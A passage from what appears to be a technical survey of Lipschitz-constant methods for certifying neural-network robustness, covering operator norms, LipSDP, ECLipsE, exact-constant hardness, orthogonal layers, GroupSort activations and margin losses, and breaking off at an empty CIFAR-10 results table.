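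The true robust radius is 1.5, so even the exact Lipschitz constant certifies only 71% of it. The margin falls at a rate of √2 from (−1, 1) to (0, 2), but at a rate of at most 1 along any straight line from the origin. A global constant must cover the steepest slope anywhere, including slopes that matter only for other inputs.

### Operator norms

A linear layer z = Wx + b has the same steepness everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm

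‖W‖_{p→q} = the largest value of ‖Wv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ 1.

Several of these norms are easy to compute:

- From ℓ∞ to ℓ∞, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.
- From ℓ1 to ℓ1, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any column.
- From ℓ2 to ℓ2, it is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. Its square is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW.
- From any norm to ℓ∞, it is the largest dual norm of a row.
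- From ℓ1 to any norm, it is the largest norm of a column, because a convex function on the ℓ1 ball is largest at a corner.

The norm of a matrix from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 or ℓ2 is NP-hard to compute. The maximum is also at a corner of the cube, but the cube has 2ⁿ corners, and finding the best one is at least as hard as finding the largest cut in a graph. For any graph, let W be the matrix with a column for each node and a row for each edge, with 1 and −1 in the columns of the edge's two ends and 0 elsewhere. A corner v of the cube gives every node a sign, and the entry of Wv for an edge is ±2 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 if they agree. So ‖Wv‖₁ is twice the number of edges between the positive and the negative nodes, and ‖Wv‖₂ is twice the square root of that number. Computing either norm would therefore give the size of the graph's largest cut, which is NP-hard to find.

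### Reaching the spectral norm from below or above

Computing the singular values of an n × n weight matrix W takes on the order of n³ operations, so for large layers people usually approximate the largest one, the spectral norm. The standard method is power iteration, described in Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan's survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The method starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is ‖Wv‖₂, which never exceeds the spectral norm because v has length 1.

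Gram iteration approaches from the other side. It replaces W by G = WᵀW, then G by GᵀG, and so on. After k rounds, the largest singular value of G is the spectral norm of W raised to the power 2ᵏ. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) is never smaller than the largest singular value, so

‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖G‖_F^(1/2ᵏ).

The first layer of the example network has WᵀW = diag(3, 2), so the spectral norm of W is √3 ≈ 1.73205. Power iteration starting from the direction (1, 1) gives the following values.

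| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.641 | 1.899 |
| 2 | 1.684 | 1.772 |
| 3 | 1.709 | 1.736 |
| 4 | 1.721 | 1.73213 |

Each round of Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, which takes more computation than multiplying a vector, but the error shrinks much faster.

The certified radius is computed by dividing by the Lipschitz constant, so an estimate that is too low makes the radius too large. For a linear classifier the radius m/L is exact, and a constant 1% too small would certify some input changes that flip the label. Power iteration can also stall at a value that is too low. In the example, starting from (0, 1) would give √2 at every step, because that vector has no component along the direction W stretches most. Power iteration is fast and differentiable, which suits training, but a certificate needs an estimate that approaches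 the constant from above and accounts for rounding errors.

### The product of layer norms

If one function amplifies changes by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two in sequence amplify them by at most L₁L₂. The product of all the linear layers' operator norms and all the activations' Lipschitz constants is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A residual block, which computes x + φ(x), contributes a factor of 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of φ.

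ReLU and tanh have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Luo and colleagues give ¼ for the sigmoid and ½ for softmax, correcting earlier papers that used 1 for both. Those overestimates only made the bound looser, but an underestimate can make it invalid. GELU has a constant of about 1.13, so treating it as 1 could understate the product of the layers' constants by a factor of 3.4 over ten layers.

In the example network, the first layer has spectral norm √3 and the margin's weights (−1, −1, 1) also have length √3. Their product is 3, which gives a certified radius of 0.5 at the origin. The layer that produces the two scores has spectral norm √2, so using the score vector instead of the margin gives a product of √6 and a smaller radius of 1.5/(√2·√6), or about 0.433.

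The product of the layers' norms, 3, is more than twice the true Lipschitz constant, √2, because the two layers' worst cases can't occur together. The first layer stretches most along x₁, where a step of 1 changes the three neurons' inputs by (1, 1, 1). The margin responds most strongly when the neurons' outputs change in the direction (1, 1, −1). For the first change to produce the second, the third neuron's output would have to fall as its input rises, but a ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises.

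In ℓ∞, the first layer has norm 2 and the last has norm 3, so their product is 6 and the certified radius is 0.25. The true constant of 2 gives a radius of 0.75. The product is too large because it assumes all three neurons can change by 2 at once, each in its most harmful direction, but the third neuron's input changes by at most 1 and the first two cannot both change by 2. Interval bound propagation, which keeps a separate range for each neuron, certified a radius of 0.375.

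In deep networks, the product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published cases in which it was between 100 and more than 10²⁰ times too large. The paper's simplest example is a pair of neurons, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but the true constant is 0 because the second neuron always outputs 0.

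Virmaux and Scaman (2018), summarised by Luo and colleagues, estimate how much depth contributes. They assume that the direction in which one layer's output is largest is unrelated to the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. For two random unit vectors u and v with many entries, the values |uᵢvᵢ| add up to about 2/π. About half of the products uᵢvᵢ are positive, and if a ReLU passes exactly those entries, they add up to about 1/π. Each activation then reduces the product of the layers' norms by a factor of about π, or about 30,000 in total for a network with ten linear layers. The result is not a bound, and the directions in trained networks are related.

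Some of the looseness comes only from how the weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the layer norms but not the function. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best such rescaling on an MNIST network with three layers and 100 neurons per layer. The search took 31 seconds and reduced the product of the norms from 26.78 to 21.94. Rescaling cannot reduce the example network's product, which is already at its minimum of 3.

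The product of the spectral norms can still be useful when training keeps those norms small. In the comparison by Chiu and colleagues, this bound certified far more images than α-CROWN on networks trained this way.

### LipSDP: a bound from the limits on slopes

LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. Take any two inputs to the network, and let Δz and Δh be the differences in one neuron's input and output. Then Δh lies between 0 and Δz, so

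Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

For an activation with slopes between α and β, the inequality is (Δh − αΔz)(βΔz − Δh) ≥ 0.

Consider a network with one hidden layer, where Δz = WΔx and the margin changes by c·Δh. Give each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and suppose that

(c·Δh)² + 2Σ λᵢΔhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ L²‖Δx‖²

holds for all vectors Δx and Δh, even those the network cannot produce. For changes that the network does produce, the sum is never negative. Dropping it leaves (c·Δh)² ≤ L²‖Δx‖², so L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

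The condition is a statement about a matrix. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The inequality holds for all vectors exactly when the matrix with block rows

(−L²I, WᵀT) and (TW, ccᵀ − 2T)

is negative semidefinite, meaning that its negative is positive semidefinite. The entries are linear in L² and the multipliers, so minimising L² is a semidefinite program.

For the example network, write Δx = (a, b) and Δh = (p, q, r), and set all three multipliers to 2. With L = 2, the right-hand side of the condition minus the left-hand side is

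(2a − p − q − r)² + (2b − p + q)² + (p − q)² + 2r².

A sum of squares is never negative, so 2 is a valid constant. It certifies a radius of 0.75 at the origin.

No other multipliers give a smaller bound, because the changes Δx = (1, 0) and Δh = (1, 1, 0) satisfy every neuron's slope limits and move the margin by 2. These changes describe a point where the first two neurons are on and the third is off. The example network has no such point, because x₁ would need to be both positive and negative. If the third neuron were ReLU(x₁ − 10) instead, such points would exist and the true Lipschitz constant would be 2. LipSDP's matrix does not contain the biases, so its bound has to hold for both networks.

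Kuang and colleagues prove that Lipschitz bounds that ignore biases, using only the weights and the slope limits of the activations, can be loose by a factor that grows in proportion to the width of a layer. For example, consider the sum of 50 neurons ReLU(x − aᵢ) minus the sum of 50 neurons ReLU(x − bᵢ). If every aᵢ equals bᵢ, the function is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If all the aᵢ are smaller than all the bᵢ, the slope reaches 50. The weights and slope limits are the same in both cases, so any bound that uses only these must be at least 50 in both. The product of the two layers' norms is 100.

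### Why the multiplier must be diagonal

The original LipSDP paper offered a tighter version whose matrix T also had entries off the diagonal, which linked pairs of neurons. It relied on applying the slope inequality to differences between neurons:

(Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)((Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This is false when, for example, the inputs of two ReLU neurons both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0, so the expression equals 1 × (0 − 1) = −1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) restricts T to diagonal matrices to avoid known counterexamples to the full-matrix version.

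In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) ran the full-matrix version of LipSDP on a small network trained on wine-quality data and got a bound of 1.30. The true constant was 1.74, so a certificate based on that bound would have been unsound. With one multiplier per neuron, LipSDP gave a valid bound of 1.84 on the same network. On a network for predicting bike rentals, the full-matrix version gave 5,895 against a true constant of 10,802. Splittgerber doesn't explain these underestimates, but an invalid inequality in the derivation is enough to cause them.

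### Solving for one layer at a time

For a deeper network, LipSDP puts the slope inequalities of every layer into one matrix with a block for each layer. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the time to solve such a semidefinite program grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

Each layer's block in the matrix interacts only with its neighbours, so ECLipsE can eliminate the layers in order. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) explain this in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which extends their earlier ECLipsE method. For ReLU networks with weight matrices W₁, …, W_N, ECLipsE works as follows.

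1. Choose a diagonal matrix T₁ for the first layer of neurons and compute X₁ = T₁ − ¼T₁W₁W₁ᵀT₁.
2. For each later layer k, choose T_k and compute X_k = T_k − ¼T_kW_kX_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀT_k. Every X must be positive definite.
3. The squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of W_N X_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ.

Each step needs matrices no larger than a single layer, so the computation grows linearly with depth. The method chooses each T_k only to make the next layer's contribution small, so its bound can be looser than LipSDP's. A faster variant replaces the small semidefinite program at each step with a formula. For the example network, T₁ = I already gives cᵀ(I − ¼WWᵀ)⁻¹c = 4, so the constant is again 2.

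*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, a 2026 paper on neural networks in control loops, notes that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments. On the MNIST network that Kuang and colleagues rescaled, ECLipsE lowered the bound to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the remaining gap nearly disappears in some other settings, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser. For large networks, a rescaled product is a sensible first attempt.

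### Exact constants

The graph from the section on operator norms also shows why exact constants are hard to compute. Suppose a network has one input for each edge and outputs the sum over all nodes of |wᵢ·x|, where wᵢ is node i's column in the matrix. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs. On each linear piece, the gradient is the sum of the columns with a plus or minus sign for each node, and its ℓ2 length is twice the square root of the number of edges between the plus and minus nodes. In a connected graph, every division of the nodes into two non-empty groups occurs on some piece. The Lipschitz constant is therefore twice the square root of the number of edges in the largest cut, so a fast exact method would also solve the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

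Splittgerber credits Virmaux and Scaman with the first proof that computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed that even approximating the constant is hard, assuming 3-SAT takes exponential time.

*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a deep ReLU network is hard to compute even when the network has a single input. The layers repeatedly fold the input range until it has a separate interval for each assignment of true or false to n variables. On each interval, the slope is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of two-literal clauses that the assignment satisfies. The largest slope therefore gives the largest number of clauses that can hold at once, and even approximating that number to within a factor of 22/21, about 5%, is NP-hard.

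Exact methods use the same techniques as complete verifiers. LipMIP, from Jordan and Dimakis, formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. LipBaB uses branch and bound for any ℓp norm, and Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends it from ReLU to all piecewise linear activations. For each region of inputs, ExLipBaB finds the neurons that can switch between linear states. It treats their slopes as intervals and multiplies the matrices using interval arithmetic. Taking the largest absolute value of each entry in the product gives a matrix whose norm is an upper bound for the region. ExLipBaB repeatedly splits the region with the highest bound until one linear piece attains the maximum.

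Splittgerber compared the methods in the ℓ2 norm on networks for small tabular datasets. The MaxMin activation groups neurons in pairs and outputs the larger and smaller value of each pair.

| Network, by layer sizes | Layer product | LipSDP with valid multipliers | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1, ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1, MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 minutes |
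| Wine, 11-12-12-1, ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1, MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 minutes |
| Bike rentals, 13-20-16-8-3, ReLU | 30,848 | did not converge | 10,802 | 11 hours |

For the first network, Splittgerber used the full-matrix version, whose value happened to lie just above the exact constant. In three of the four cases where LipSDP gave a usable value, that value was within 11% of the exact constant, and in the fourth it was almost twice the exact constant. Exact computation took 11 hours for a network with 44 hidden neurons and had not finished after 12 hours for a ReLU version of the larger wine network.

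Sampling scales to larger networks, but it can't give the upper bound that a certificate needs. The gradient at any point inside a linear piece has a norm no larger than the Lipschitz constant, so the largest norm over many sampled points is a lower bound, much as an attack gives an upper bound on the smallest margin. CLEVER, a method from 2018, estimates the maximum by fitting a statistical distribution to such samples, but an estimate can't support a certificate either. Nazarov and colleagues compared the approaches on untrained networks with 64 neurons per layer and a 60-second time limit. LipMIP handled three hidden layers, LipSDP handled nine, and sampling 50,000 points handled eleven, or 704 neurons. ConvLarge, by comparison, has 65,000 neurons.

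The next table lists the ℓ2 bounds for the example network with the gradient that determines each one.

| Bound | Constant | Radius at the origin | Gradient behind the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product, score vector | √6 | 0.433 | does not correspond to one margin gradient |
| Layer product, margin | 3 | 0.5 | (−3, 0), with a slope of −1 for the third neuron |
| LipSDP | 2 | 0.75 | (−2, 0), with the first two neurons on and the third off |
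| Exact constant | √2 | 1.06 | (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), on real pieces |
| True robust radius | | 1.5 | a slope of 1 along lines from the origin |

### Local constants

Part of the remaining gap comes from using one constant for every input. A local constant on the ball of radius ε around x needs to cover only the pieces inside the ball. It certifies a radius equal to the smaller of ε and m(x)/L, since the bound may not hold outside the ball.

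The example network has a margin of 0.5 at (1, 0). Within the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around this point, the inputs of the first two neurons stay above 0.29 and the input of the third stays at or above 0.5, so all three neurons are on. The gradient of the margin is therefore (−1, 0) throughout the ball, and the local Lipschitz constant is 1. This gives a certified radius of 0.5, which is exact because the margin reaches zero at (1.5, 0). The global constant gives only 0.354. A local constant does not help at the origin, because the steep pieces touch that point.

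In general, some neurons in the ball are unstable, and their slopes can be anything from 0 to 1. Fast-Lip, a method from 2018 by Weng and colleagues, uses pre-activation bounds to find them and then bounds each entry of the gradient separately. Consider the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4 around (0.5, 0). The third neuron is always on, while the first two have unknown slopes s₁ and s₂. The gradient is

(1 − s₁ − s₂, s₂ − s₁).

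Each entry can range from −1 to 1, so bounding the entries separately gives a bound of 2 on the ℓ1 norm. But the norm is at most 1 for all s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1. The bound is loose because it ignores the dependence between the entries, just as interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between neurons.

Xu and Sivaranjani instead build local information into the layer-by-layer calculation. At each layer, the method bounds how far each neuron's input can move inside the ball, and uses this to narrow the limits α and β on that neuron's slope. A stable ReLU has a single slope, 0 or 1. A tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. Narrower limits at one layer tighten the bound for the next. In their experiments, the result approached the exact norm of the gradient matrix at the centre as the ball shrank.

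Smaller regions also speed up exact methods. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, Splittgerber's method needed about six minutes to find the global constant of 4.23. On the box where every input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, it took 5.1 seconds and found a constant of 3.32.

### Why attention has no global constant

The attention layers of a standard transformer have no finite global Lipschitz constant, so none of these methods can give one. The products inside attention make its slope grow with the size of the input.

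A sequence of two positions, each holding a single number, is enough to show this. Set all the weight matrices to 1. The scores for the first position are x₁² and x₁x₂. Softmax turns them into weights, and the output is the weighted average of x₁ and x₂. At x₁ = 0 both scores are zero, so each weight is ½ and the output is x₂/2. Raising x₁ by a small amount s shifts about s·x₂/4 of the weight to x₂. The output therefore changes at the rate

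½ + x₂²/4.

This rate is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and 2,500.5 for x₂ = 100, so no single constant covers all inputs. Luo and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kim and colleagues for the general case. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem. Brau and colleagues note that its amplification grows without limit as the values it normalises become nearly equal.

Attention layers do have local Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues (2024) for inputs of ℓ2 norm at most δ. For large δ, it grows like δ² and like the square root of the sequence length. With 50 positions, weight matrices of norm 1 and δ = 10, the bound is about 2,460 for a single layer with one attention head. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

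## Building networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The bounds in the previous section are loose partly because the networks were trained without regard for them. One can instead build a network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1, and keep them within that limit during training. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz at any depth, so a single forward pass gives a certified ℓ2 radius equal to the margin divided by √2. The choice of 1 is only a convention, since multiplying all the scores by 10 would multiply both the margin and the constant by 10 and leave the radius unchanged.

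Keeping the network's true Lipschitz constant close to the limit of 1 is hard. If the layers shrink most changes to their inputs, the true constant falls far below 1, and the margins and certified radii shrink with it. A good layer preserves the size of most changes and never increases it.

### Orthogonal and nearly orthogonal weights

Spectral normalisation, the simplest method, divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm. The first layer of the example network stretches changes along x₁ by √3 and changes along x₂ by √2. After the division, the factors are 1 and 0.82, so changes along x₂ shrink by 18%, and ten such layers in a row could shrink them by 87%.

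An orthogonal matrix, a square matrix with WᵀW = I, preserves the ℓ₂ norm of every vector, because ‖Wv‖₂² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖₂². An ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality. A penalty on the size of WᵀW − I pulls the weights back, but only close to orthogonal, which is not enough for a proof. Most methods therefore train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute W from it with a formula that gives an orthogonal matrix for every θ.

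One such formula is the Cayley transform. Let A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A, and let

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The proof that W is orthogonal has three steps.

1. The inverse exists. The number vᵀAv equals its own transpose, vᵀAᵀv = −vᵀAv, so it is zero. If (I + A)v = 0, then 0 = vᵀ(I + A)v = ‖v‖₂², so v = 0.
2. Transposing turns I + A into I − A and the reverse, so Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A).
3. Hence WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The two middle factors give I − A² in either order, so we can swap them, and everything cancels to I.

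For example, if A has rows (0, −½) and (½, 0), then W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation.

The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is also orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric, because its transpose is exp(−A), which is its inverse. A program has to stop the series somewhere, and the resulting matrix can stretch vectors. For the same A, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 0.8%, and 32 such layers could stretch a vector by 28%.

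A block reflector, W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, reflects every vector across the subspace perpendicular to the columns of V. Reflecting twice restores the vector, and W is symmetric, so WᵀW = W² = I. If V is the single column (1, −1), the reflection swaps a vector's two coordinates.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, used an iteration by Björck and Bowie that repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each round turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. The normalised example layer's singular value of 0.82 becomes 0.953, then 0.997, then 0.99998. If s is between 0 and 1, the result never exceeds 1, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz bound looser but, apart from rounding error, still valid. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds per training step and 15 or more at the end.

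Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid inverses and iterations. They rescale the columns of θ:

W = θD^(−1/2), where Dᵢᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of G = θᵀθ.

Since vᵢvⱼ is never larger in size than (vᵢ² + vⱼ²)/2,

‖θv‖₂² = Σ Gᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ|(vᵢ² + vⱼ²)/2 = Σ Dᵢᵢvᵢ².

Replacing v with D^(−1/2)v gives ‖Wv‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₂. In the example network's first layer, G is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, so the method divides the columns by √3 and √2, which makes both stretching factors 1.

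### Convolutions and residual layers

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small kernel of weights across the image. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. But if the convolution wraps around the image's edges, a Fourier transform turns it into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. The transform preserves lengths, so applying the Cayley formula at every frequency gives an orthogonal convolution. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every such layer, even after training. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) instead computes an explicit kernel, and its layer took at most 13% longer than an ordinary convolution in an ImageNet test.

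A residual block x + φ(x) can double a change even if φ is 1-Lipschitz. One remedy is a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)φ(x). The convex potential layer gets by without one:

y = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The proof uses the same slope inequality as LipSDP. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δz = WΔx and Δh be the differences before and after the ReLU. Then

‖Δy‖₂² = ‖Δx‖₂² − (4/‖W‖₂²) Δz·Δh + (4/‖W‖₂⁴) ‖WᵀΔh‖₂².

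The last term is at most (4/‖W‖₂²)‖Δh‖₂², so the two correction terms sum to at most −(4/‖W‖₂²) Δh·(Δz − Δh). This bound is never positive, because each neuron's Δh lies between 0 and its Δz. Therefore ‖Δy‖₂ ≤ ‖Δx‖₂.

Layers of this type have one inner weight matrix. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) derives residual blocks with several inner matrices and a bounded Lipschitz constant. It reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over a related single-matrix layer, tested on 121 tabular datasets rather than images.

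### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and two ReLUs compute it:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The ℓ∞ norms are 1 and 2, so their product is also 2. Scaling the weights so that the product is 1 gives a network that computes |x|/2, with half the margin.

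Anil and colleagues proved that a plain feed-forward network must be linear if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, every activation is elementwise, non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, and the gradient of the output has length 1 almost everywhere. In a ReLU network, no layer can lengthen the gradient as it travels back, and a ReLU that is off sets its entry to zero. To keep the gradient's length at 1 almost everywhere, every neuron that carries any of it must always be on, which makes its ReLU the identity. In their experiments, tightening the Lipschitz limit pushed ReLU networks in this direction, with neurons staying on most of the time.

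A gradient of length 1 makes the certificate exact. If the margin falls more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows, dividing the margin by that constant understates the distance to the boundary.

In ℓ∞, the waste grows with the number of bends. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, consider the function a ReLU network computes along a line through its input space. They add up all the changes in its slope and the sizes of its slopes at the two ends, and prove that the total is at most twice the product of the layer norms. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product is at least 2. Every further bend in a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 adds 2, so a zigzag with n bends needs a product of at least n + 1, although its constant is still 1. (The paper extends the result to ℓ2 through an inequality between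 matrix norms that is false in general, but the theorem of Anil and colleagues covers that case.)

ReLU is less of a problem in residual layers. With W = 1 and b = 0, the convex potential layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope ±1 everywhere except at 0 and so uses the full Lipschitz bound of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set.

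### Activations that sort

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and maps a pair (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only reorders the numbers, so at almost every point the gradient keeps its length as it passes back through GroupSort.

A network with MaxMin can compute the absolute value exactly. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product of their norms equals the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

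The same trick gives the example network a better certificate. Consider a network that computes

m′ = 1.5 − max(x₁, |x₂|).

The new network's first layer outputs x₁, x₂/√2 and −x₂/√2, and MaxMin sorts the last two. The second layer outputs x₁ and |x₂|, MaxMin sorts them, and the output is 1.5 minus the larger. Every weight matrix has norm 1. For x₁ ≥ 0, the new network has the same margin as the original. Its certified radius at the origin is 1.5, which is the true robust radius. The original network's certified radius there was 0.5 using the product of the layer norms and 1.06 using the exact Lipschitz constant. The two networks differ for negative x₁. For example, the original classifies (−2, 2) as A, while the new one classifies it as B.

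Other activations also keep the gradient's length. Taking the absolute value of some neurons is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. Rotating (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a − b, a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives (|a − b| + a + b)/2 and (a + b − |a − b|)/2, which are the maximum and minimum of a and b. Kuang and colleagues replace each value z with the pair (cos z, sin z), whose derivative always has length 1. With this activation, the plain product of layer norms gave a lower training objective than four specialised constructions, including AOL and the convex potential layer, at most of the Lipschitz limits they tested.

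### Losses that ask for a margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, in which case its certified radii are correct but too small to be useful. The loss therefore has to encourage a margin M above √2·ε, where ε is the target radius. For the common radius of 36/255, this threshold is about 0.2.

The hinge loss does this directly. It is max(0, √2·ε − M), so it stops pushing once the input is certified. A smoother version subtracts an offset u from the true class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With two classes, this gives

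t·log(1 + exp((u − M)/t)),

which approaches the hinge max(0, u − M) as t shrinks. Brau and colleagues report that a larger t helps certified accuracy at large radii but lowers standard accuracy.

GloRo adds an "abstain" class whose score is the best rival's score plus √2·ε. The input is certified exactly when the predicted class scores higher than this added class, so ordinary cross-entropy over the extended list of classes rewards certification. EMMA adapts the offset to each image's closest rivals, instead of requiring the full radius against every class. Logit annealing reduces the reward for margins already well above the target, so that training concentrates on the images near the threshold.

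### Does a Lipschitz limit cost accuracy?

Huster and colleagues argued that Lipschitz constraints, in the form used in 2018, limit what a network can fit. They trained ReLU networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalised the product of the layer norms. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but then only lowered accuracy, and extra layers helped little. Results were about as poor on the training images as on the test images, which suggests the networks could not fit the task.

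They did not blame the Lipschitz constant itself. They show that if any two points of different classes are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies every point correctly with a robust radius of c/2. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in ℓ2 from the nearest image of another class, so those images could in principle have a radius of 2.29, which is 16 times the usual 36/255. But such a function memorises the data and would probably do badly on new images.

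Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, reply that a Lipschitz limit does not restrict classification. If a network g has constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same decisions. This is correct, but the rescaling does not improve the certificates. Dividing the example network's margin by √2 makes the margin 1-Lipschitz but leaves the certified radius at the origin at 1.06.

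Their stronger argument uses the signed distance function, which is a point's distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz for any boundary, however jagged, and its certificate is exactly the robust radius. The sorting network above equals this function everywhere in A's region. Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so such networks can fit training data in practice too.

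In their view, the loss explains the poor reputation of these networks. Cross-entropy for two classes is log(1 + exp(−τyf)), where y is the label, 1 or −1, f is the output and τ is a scale that most software sets to 1. If an image lies 0.5 from the boundary, a 1-Lipschitz f cannot exceed 0.5 there, so the loss cannot fall below 0.474. Training then keeps favoring larger margins on easy images at the expense of hard ones. With τ = 20, the same image can reach a loss of 0.00005, and hard images account for most of the remaining loss. An unconstrained network avoids the problem because its Lipschitz constant grows without limit, which helps explain why ordinary networks are so hard to certify.

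Raising τ therefore favours accuracy over large certificates. As τ approaches zero, training finds the classifier with the largest average certificate, counting wrong answers as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that this classifier's accuracy can be close to chance. By tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, though the certificates at that setting are small.

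The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. ReLU networks with a limited layer product cannot represent some useful functions that the full class of 1-Lipschitz functions contains. Even when a useful function exists, it may be hard to find from a limited number of images, and the best current networks show how large that difficulty is.

### LipNeXt and current ℓ2 results

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) appears to have the highest published ℓ2 results for 1-Lipschitz networks. The network stores orthogonal matrices directly and updates each one by multiplying it by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. Because A is small, the first few terms of the exponential's power series approximate it well enough, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

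LipNeXt uses no convolutions. It mixes neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of its channels by one pixel, between multiplications by orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues base this design on a proof that a single-channel convolution that preserves all lengths can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. In one dimension, this is because such a kernel must have a dot product of zero with every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had two or more non-zero weights, shifting it by the distance between the first and the last would leave only one non-zero term in the dot product, which then could not be zero. The paper states the result for every kernel size, but it needs a kernel smaller than about half the image. On a circle of four pixels, for example, the kernel ½, ½, ½, −½ also preserves lengths.

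The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. BRONet uses block reflectors. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
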